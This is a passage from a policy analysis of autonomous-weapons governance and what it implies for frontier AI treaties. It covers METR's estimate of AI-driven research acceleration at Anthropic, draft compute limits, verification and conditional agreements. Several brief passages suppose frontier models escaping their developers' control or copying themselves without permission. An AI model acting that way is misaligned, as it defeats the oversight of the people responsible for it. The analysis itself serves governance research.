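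OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. The contract wording it published bars the Pentagon from using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This clause may add little to Directive 3000.09, which requires only an "appropriate" level of human judgment, and the Pentagon could change what the clause prohibits by changing the directive. Supplying the models only through the cloud, as OpenAI does, is probably a more useful safeguard, because it means they can't run on board a drone that has lost its radio link.

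In June the White House memorandum turned the government's position into a general policy. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system on which American forces depend. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, interprets this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's wording is a little narrower, and a company might still negotiate written limits, but it would have difficulty enforcing them if it could no longer switch the system off.

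The dispute was about the use of frontier AI models in autonomous weapons, but the Congressional Research Service found no public sign that any were being used that way. AI was already in use to support targeting decisions. Claude reportedly helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began the day after Trump's order, according to NOTUS. Neither Anthropic's two exclusions nor the Geneva definition covered this use, because people formally approved the targets.

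### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft's decision in 2025 affected a customer much more closely connected to the strikes in Gaza. On 6 August, *The Guardian*, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Some of their sources said officers had used the recordings to prepare airstrikes. The Israeli military responded that Microsoft was not storing or processing data for it.

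Microsoft had found no evidence in an earlier review that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. It then hired a law firm to look again, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. He said the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft had not read the customer's data, but Smith said its own business records supported parts of the newspaper's account.

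Microsoft acted 50 days after the first report, far faster than any government body in this history, but the restriction was narrow. The company kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, including those for cybersecurity, and the decision did not apply to Lavender or the Gospel as such. *The Guardian* reported that the unit had moved its data out within days of the August article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. An Israeli official claimed that the restriction did no operational damage.

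Microsoft enforced a rule against one unit of a foreign military, and the Israeli government had little power to punish the company, while Anthropic tried to hold its own government to a rule. Neither company could stop its customer from switching to a competitor, so a supplier's condition works best when the product has no good substitute or when other suppliers adopt the same condition.

### Speed and durability

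| Rule | Time to make | Whom it binds | What happened under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 revision | about a year | US armed forces | president ordered a rewrite after 40 months |
| US-led political declaration | nine months | 58 states, by promise only | nobody can check compliance |
| Anthropic's exclusions | the company's own decision | the Pentagon's use of Claude | government ordered agencies to stop using Claude |
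| Microsoft's restriction | 50 days | one Israeli unit | unit reportedly moved its data |

Critics object that governments and suppliers can withdraw these rules as quickly as they made them. The table mostly supports this. A country that leaves the landmine treaty must explain itself publicly and wait six months, but the Pentagon can waive its review for an urgent need without public notice. The original directive is a partial exception because it lasted more than a decade, probably because it placed little burden on the armed forces. It only added a review, which they could get waived. An administration would have had more reason to change or withdraw a real prohibition.

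Supporters reply that quick rules create definitions and habits that a treaty can later build on. The evidence supports them well on definitions, since the Geneva definition of September 2026 nearly matches the Pentagon's older distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* argues that the Pentagon's definitions are too imprecise because many existing weapons fit more than one of them, depending on their operating mode. A gun that shoots down rockets is an example. The Geneva definition avoids part of this problem by counting any weapon with an autonomous mode, even if its crew seldom uses that mode, but negotiators still have to write rules for each way of using the weapon.

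The evidence that habits make a treaty easier to join is weaker. An army that already tests its weapons against enemy countermeasures, trains operators and keeps legal reviews on file would have little to change under a treaty with the same requirements. But the Pentagon had the written procedures for years and still left most of the posts in its responsible AI office empty. Its newer habits may make a treaty harder to accept. The November memo set a deadline of 4 December 2026 for instructions to the armed services on career fields in robotics, and officers who build careers on unmanned weapons will have a personal reason to oppose limits on them.

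## What the drone case implies for governing frontier AI

As with autonomous weapons, governments would have to finish a treaty on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) before the danger arrives, and the states that can build the technology would have to accept it. Evidence from the autumn of 2026 suggests that little time may be left. States have stronger reasons to refuse than they had with drones, but a treaty would be easier to enforce because few organisations can train such models.

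### Is AI research speeding up?

Some people have short timelines, meaning they expect AI to match or exceed people at most intellectual work within a few years. Their forecasts often rely on a feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI. Experts at a July 2025 workshop in Washington disagreed about whether this loop would matter much. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports that some observers expected a rapid acceleration, while others saw only better software tools.

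More than a year later, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, tried to measure the effect at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and headcount. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

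The main measurement is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index for Anthropic's models has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR is confident the acceleration is not explained by faster growth in computing power.

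Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" because it might help competitors. The estimate covers tasks with clear right answers, and progress on those may not carry over to running a company or planning a war.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out what a doubling would imply. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.) She treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the methods. If efficiency normally grows at rate *s* and computing power at rate *c*, capability grows at *s* + *c*. To double that rate without faster growth in computing power, efficiency must grow at 2*s* + *c*, which is 2 + *c*/*s* times its old rate. Cotra's figure of 2.5 to 3 times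 corresponds to computing power having contributed 50% to 100% as much growth as efficiency.

She then assumes that researchers' labour and the computing power for their experiments matter equally, so that research output grows with the square root of labour. Making research two to three times as fast would therefore take four to nine times the labour. Because good ideas also get harder to find, she settles on about ten times the labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

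That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because people judge their own speed badly. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster when the tools had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved enormously since, but there is little reason to think that programmers have become better at judging their own speed. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain. If the acceleration keeps compounding, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) takes this possibility seriously in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* because METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, though he allows that one might appear or that the estimates might be wrong.

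By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind, although AI has taken over some parts of the work. The news site Decrypt reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Google attributed its newest model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

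But in an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements don't necessarily conflict, because AI could speed up many parts of the work without yet raising the overall rate of progress. The October finding is better evidence because it rests on a measurement, while an executive has reasons to sound impressive. Still, the finding is only limited reassurance, because a treaty has to be ready before AI raises the overall rate at the fastest developer, not just the average one.

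### How good are the forecasts?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd forecast that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94 per cent by September.

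Forecasts for a single year look better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40 per cent for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, against a result of 40.7. On a test of computer use, forecasters expected 60 per cent and models scored 72.6. The large miss was on hacking, where models beat the median forecast by 20 percentage points. Underestimating hacking ability matters more to governments than a miss in mathematics would.

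Both comparisons are about test scores, and Todd's also covers company revenue. Neither measures how long it will be before AI becomes dangerous, but they do make it unwise to plan on having ten years just because most experts once expected at least that long.

### Which treaties would have been ready?

The table applies the lead-time test to the seven weapons treaties compared earlier, whose durations ran from 15 months for outer space to 205 for chemical weapons. The last column counts from when governments recognised the danger, so it includes the years before negotiations began.

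| Lead time | Ready in time if negotiations start at once | Ready in time counting from recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | none | none |
| 3 years | outer space, landmines | none |
| 5 years | also blinding lasers, cluster munitions, nuclear prohibition; test ban borderline | none |
| 10 years | all except chemical weapons | landmines, test ban; outer space borderline |

No treaty in the sample would have been ready within one year. To finish in three, governments would have needed to match one of the two fastest treaties, neither of which had inspectors checking factories. Five years would have been enough for most of the treaties, but only if governments had started at once.

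Governments arguably recognised the danger from frontier AI in November 2023, when 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. It acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. By December 2026, 37 months later, governments had not begun to negotiate a treaty on frontier AI. The landmine treaty took 29 months from the start of negotiations to entry into force.

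Faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare a treaty. Suppose officials had judged in 2025 that a dangerous capability was three years away at the pace of progress they were used to. At twice that pace, it would be 18 months away. METR would not be surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old one, which would leave about 28 or 12 months. The landmine treaty, which took 29 months, would have been late in all three cases, while the Outer Space Treaty would have been ready in the 18-month and 28-month cases.

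It is also harder to tell when the lead time will end for frontier AI than it was for drones. Before drones change a war, an army has to buy thousands of them and train soldiers, and outsiders can watch this happen. A frontier model might become dangerous as soon as a company finishes training it, if thieves copy it or the company can't control it. Other dangers, such as mass unemployment or the model's use in military planning, would come only as people adopted it. Negotiators therefore have less time to agree on a treaty against theft or loss of control than on one against the dangers that come with adoption.

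### Drones and frontier AI compared

| | AI-guided drones | Frontier AI | Which is easier to govern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | hundreds of manufacturers and workshops | perhaps a dozen companies, mostly American and Chinese | frontier AI |
| Cost | $50 to $100 for terminal guidance | hundreds of millions of dollars or more to train one model | frontier AI |
| Physical bottleneck | hardly any, since cameras and small computers are ordinary goods | advanced chips and large data centres | frontier AI |
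| Verification | a software update can change the weapon | sites are visible, but what runs inside is not | frontier AI, in part |
| Military value | high for one task | potentially high for most tasks | drones |
| Commercial value | modest | very large | drones |
| Reversibility | armies can destroy their stocks | nobody can recall a published model | drones |

The first four rows favour a frontier AI treaty. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. A single Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them. A government that wanted to limit training could start with these suppliers. Nobody has comparable control over the drone trade, where a small workshop can buy a camera and a minicomputer and copy the software.

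The bottleneck applies to training more than to use. Once a company has a finished model, it can copy the file at almost no cost, and other developers can train cheaper models on its answers. Training to a given level of performance also takes less computing power over time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the amount needed had halved about every eight months. At that rate, three years of progress would cut the requirement by a factor of about 23 (2 to the power of 36 ÷ 8), so a treaty would probably have to keep lowering any limit on training compute.

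Limits on frontier AI would be easier to verify than limits on drones, but verification is far from solved. Satellites can see a large data centre and its power supply, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. According to the paper, engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these tools.

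METR's work at Anthropic resembled a small-scale inspection of an unusually cooperative company. Anthropic let the evaluators in, showed them confidential data and could withhold the details from everyone else. An inspector working for a rival government would need to see similar evidence, and the company would have a much stronger reason to redact it. The Chemical Weapons Convention solved a similar problem by letting factories protect trade secrets during inspections, but its negotiators needed years to agree on how.

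The rest of the table counts against a treaty. Military interest best explains why there is no treaty on autonomous weapons, and frontier AI is useful to armies for much more than steering drones. It is also useful to nearly every business. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. No company lost much when governments banned blinding lasers, but a limit on training would threaten some of the most valuable companies in the world and the tax revenue, jobs and investments that depend on them.

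Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what harm it will do. The dilemma is worse for a product that earns money quickly, because people gain a stake in it sooner. In Ukraine, a group of companies and commanders with a stake in terminal guidance formed within about two years, and it was much smaller than the group with a stake in frontier AI.

Governments may have a stronger reason to limit frontier AI than to limit autonomous drones. A drone mostly endangers the enemy and any civilians nearby, so the state that owns it has only a moderate interest in restraint. But a model that escapes its developer's control could harm the developer's own country first. If the American and Chinese governments both believed this, each would have a selfish reason to want limits on itself as well as on its rival. Governments that doubt it will see only the advantages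 they would be giving up.

A late treaty is less useful when what it bans can't be destroyed. The landmine treaty came decades after armies began to use mines and still led governments to destroy 55 million of them. A late treaty on autonomous drones could similarly save lives in the next war. But a treaty that forbids publishing a certain kind of AI model would not remove the copies that people have already downloaded. A late treaty might still work for a model that no one had released or stolen, because the company that made it could delete it.

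### Does the analogy mislead?

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, who studied AI and arms control for the Center for a New American Security in 2022, would dispute part of this comparison. They argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, widespread and mostly civilian, and that states are more likely to agree on limits for particular military uses than for AI as a whole. On their view, limits on autonomous weapons should have been easier to agree on than broader limits on AI, so the failure in Geneva is a bad sign for broader agreements. This is a strong argument against a ban on AI in general, but a weaker one against a limit on the largest training runs, because only a few companies can carry them out.

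Max Tegmark, a physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told the Associated Press after the November conference that "States have agreed it is sufficient to just talk about the issue". *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), which quotes him, calls the outcome the latest failure to set guardrails for AI. Tegmark's remark describes the result in Geneva fairly, but it overlooks the many states that asked for more than talk. It is little help in governing frontier AI, because the states and companies that would have to be persuaded are not quite the same as in Geneva.

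Russia could block a protocol in Geneva and fights with the weapons under discussion, but it is not among the leading developers of frontier models. A frontier AI agreement could therefore probably do without Russia for several years, though it would need the United States and China.

### Red lines by the end of 2026

The proposals for governing frontier AI differ mainly in whose agreement they require. The broadest was the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate, announced at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce the agreement.

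The call left governments to choose the red lines but gave examples, such as AI that copies itself without permission, AI in command of nuclear weapons, and weapons that kill without meaningful human control. The Geneva talks were about the last example, so the November conference directly tested one red line, and governments would not commit to it.

With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments had announced no general agreement on red lines either. Two days after Ressa's announcement, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. The General Assembly has created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments, both limited to civilian uses. In February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel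 can describe risks, but neither it nor the dialogue can make binding rules.

Supporters of red lines argue that a short list of prohibitions is easier to agree on than a full system of regulation, and that many governments already accept most of the list in principle. The 1995 laser protocol supports their argument, since its narrow prohibition made agreement possible. A sceptic could answer that a red line is only as clear as its definition. Diplomats in Geneva spent much of their time on the words "meaningful human control", and "copies itself without permission" could be as hard to define, because engineers routinely let AI agents start other agents.

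If governments adopted red lines for frontier AI by vote in the UN General Assembly, no single state could block them, as one can in the Geneva talks. This would not fix the more important failure of the talks, because a majority that passed a resolution over American objections still couldn't make American companies comply.

### A treaty that limits training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, published a complete draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that stops the development of more capable AI until people know how to develop it safely. Existing models would stay in use.

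The draft treaty would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and have inspectors monitor those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip from 2022, would have to be in a monitored facility. The treaty would also forbid research that makes training much more efficient, which would weaken the limit.

An H100 chip in practice carries out about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so one chip would need about 79 years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations (10²⁴ ÷ 4 × 10¹⁴ = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds). A thousand chips could finish in about 29 days. Sixteen chips, the largest group that could legally escape monitoring, would need about five years, so a cheat would have to hide far more chips or wait that long.

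The limit is strict, since GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, twenty times the maximum. But if efficiency kept improving at the rate Ho and colleagues measured, a legal training run would produce a model about as capable as GPT-4 within three years, so the draft also bans research into making training more efficient. That ban is the hardest part to enforce, because inspectors can count chips but cannot easily detect a researcher working out an idea at home. AI systems that do research would make it even easier to work in small groups.

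Critics also object to restricting who can build AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that such policies are difficult to enforce and leave society dependent on a few developers. After company leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, some critics suspected that large laboratories wanted regulation to shield them from smaller competitors, which could not afford to comply as they could, according to cnBeta's Chinese technology report *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026). This objection applies more to licensing rules than to MIRI's draft, which would affect the largest companies most.

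MIRI's plan avoids the consensus rule, since a coalition could begin without waiting for every state. It also gives verification more weight than anything proposed in Geneva. But it depends entirely on the two governments with the most to lose, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. The plan would require them to give up the leading technology of the decade, rather than one kind of weapon as in Geneva, so the unwillingness that stopped the weapons treaty is stronger here.

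### Agreements that wait for a warning

Governments that won't accept limits now might agree to accept them if a specified danger appears. Holden Karnofsky described this idea in 2024 as an if-then commitment, under which a developer whose model can do a certain dangerous thing must have certain protections or stop. He was thinking mainly of companies and national rules. Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed an international version in 2025, in which safety institutes from several countries would audit models above a threshold of computing power and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable.

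This approach would get the slow work done before a warning came. Diplomats would negotiate the text, parliaments would ratify it, and inspectors would practise, all before the main restrictions took effect. After a warning, only activation would have to fit into the time left. A treaty that took 42 months to prepare could take effect in a few weeks. It might also be easier to sign, because a government that thinks the danger is imaginary would expect the main restrictions never to take effect.

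Anthropic's threshold shows how difficult the trigger would be to apply. According to Cotra's summary, the company's safety policy sets a warning level for AI-driven acceleration. That level is reached when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August the company said publicly that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version, where it called a factor of two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

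In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. If the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, Anthropic acknowledged it nearly four months late.

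Even when everyone acts honestly, it can be unclear whether a threshold has been crossed. METR's best estimate of the acceleration on the main index is 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That result would not have triggered a rule requiring a best estimate above 2, or one requiring near-certainty, but it would have triggered a rule requiring only a plausible case. Rival governments would each argue for the reading that suited them, and the company under suspicion would hold all the information. Lorica raises the more basic difficulty of defining AI-driven self-improvement.

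A conditional treaty could still use a cruder trigger that outsiders can see, such as a training run above a certain size or a serious accident. Crude triggers will sometimes activate the treaty unnecessarily, but they are harder to dispute. The treaty would also have to specify who decides whether to activate it. If the members decided by consensus, one government could block activation when it was most needed, as one government can block decisions in the Geneva talks. An automatic trigger, or a vote that no single state can block, would avoid this problem.

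The drone war gives another reason to doubt conditional agreements. Jamming made autonomy more attractive just as its dangers became real, and Ukraine suspended a treaty it had ratified in peacetime. A warning about frontier AI might likewise convince each government that the technology has become valuable enough to race for. Conditional agreements therefore deal well with the slowness of negotiations, but they only postpone the question of whether governments will accept limits, and governments may be less willing when they finally have to decide.

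### A pact among a few

A treaty limiting frontier AI would need far fewer signatories than the landmine ban did. If the United States, China and the countries that supply the chips agreed on a limit, hardly anyone else could exceed it for some years. The closest precedent is the 1963 test ban, which three governments finished negotiating in less than two weeks once they agreed to leave out underground tests, which they could not verify. An AI treaty could similarly leave out research and small clusters and cover only training runs that need a large data centre.

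Cullen O'Keefe proposed a version without China in *Chips for Peace* (2024). The United States and its allies would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with countries that join, and keep advanced chips from those that don't. Unlike the Geneva talks, the plan offers members something in return for restraint. But it also treats China, the most important outsider, as an adversary. China would have a strong reason to build its own chip industry and no reason to limit its models. Over time, the pact would lose the control over advanced chips on which it depends.

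A pact that includes China would have to start from very little trust. The United States and China have agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024. They could do this quickly, without a UN conference, because neither wanted to hand that decision to AI and nobody asked for inspections. Limits on AI training would be harder to agree on, because both governments want to train more capable models and the limits would bring demands for inspections.

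AI companies might agree to limits before governments do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September 2026 and offered to admit outside evaluators, and cnBeta reports that OpenAI publicly agreed. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* discusses a proposal by Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, for outside testing that could become stricter and extend to a coordinated slowdown among the frontier laboratories. Jack Clark of Anthropic welcomed the proposal. A handful of executives can reach an agreement much faster than governments can negotiate a treaty, but a company that expects its competitors to break the agreement will be tempted to break it first. Competition law may also forbid rivals to agree on how fast to develop their products, unless a government approves. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also showed that a company's restraint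 can end when its own government objects.

A small pact among the main possessors would not need the consensus of 128 states. It would also avoid the usual weakness of a treaty made outside the CCW, which is that the main possessors stay away. But they would still have to agree to it, and middle powers that want protection would have no say in it, although they would bear some of the risk.

### National law first

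Governments can regulate the companies on their own territory without other countries' agreement. The European Union proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and began applying the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025, 51 months later. Developers of the largest models, by default those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must assess serious risks and report serious incidents. California moved faster with its frontier AI law, SB 53. A state senator introduced it in January 2025, the governor signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report safety incidents.

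| Measure | Months from proposal to effect | What it demands of frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 12 | publish safety plans, report incidents |
| Rules for large models in the EU's AI Act | 51 | assess and reduce risks, report incidents |
| Median weapons treaty | 42, from start of negotiations | usually a prohibition |

National law is thus not always faster than a treaty, and the national law that did move quickly requires much less. A law requiring companies to stop training would face the same opposition as a treaty requiring it, but in one capital instead of several.

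Laws can spread without a treaty. Siegmann and Anderljung argued in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that companies would probably apply some EU rules worldwide, because running two versions of a product is expensive, and that other governments would copy parts of them. Rules about how developers test a model can spread this way, since a company usually trains one model for every market. Limits on capability spread less well, because a company can withhold its strongest model from Europe and sell it elsewhere, or use it privately for research.

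The Pentagon's directive anticipated the Geneva definition, which suggests that national rules on frontier AI could help prepare for international ones. If American, European and Chinese laws all required developers to report large training runs and serious accidents, negotiators would have records to compare and officials who knew how to read them. They could then concentrate on the terms that states find difficult to accept. Incident reports would also help them decide what should trigger a conditional agreement.

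Foreign governments can't veto a national law. But national laws don't reduce the fear of falling behind a rival, which is probably the strongest argument against strict laws in both Washington and Beijing. They also cover armies poorly. The EU's AI Act exempts military uses, and a government that wants a powerful model for its own forces can exempt itself from almost any domestic rule.

### Preparing for harm

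In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. They accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine most of its effects. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence.

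Resilience could mean hospitals that can keep operating during a cyberattack, faster ways to detect a new disease, or software companies that fix faults before attackers find them. A country can start on any of these alone, without Russia's agreement and without knowing which model will cause the harm or how soon.

The evidence on speed partly supports the three writers. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and on open-ended ones. Ukraine fits their view less well, because its army adopted AI-guided drones within about two years, faster than organisations usually adopt technology. An army that fears defeat changes quickly, and companies afraid of losing to a competitor might do the same.

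The same war also provides an example of resilience. No treaty protected Ukraine from Russian drones, so the country relies on defences such as its microphone network, which engineers adapt to each new type of drone. These defences saved lives, but they did not stop the attacks on Kyiv in December. Ukraine could develop them because each attack was small enough for the country to survive and learn from. A society can't learn in this way from an engineered pandemic that kills much of its population, or from an AI system that nobody can switch off.

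Resilience is the only one of these approaches that can work despite both unwillingness and delay, because it doesn't require anyone to give anything up. For the same reason, it leaves every developer free to continue. Governments could combine it with any of the other approaches, and a state that expects little from negotiations has the most reason to start. Resilience competes for funding mainly with ordinary spending, and governments have to pay for the defences years before anyone can tell whether they were necessary.
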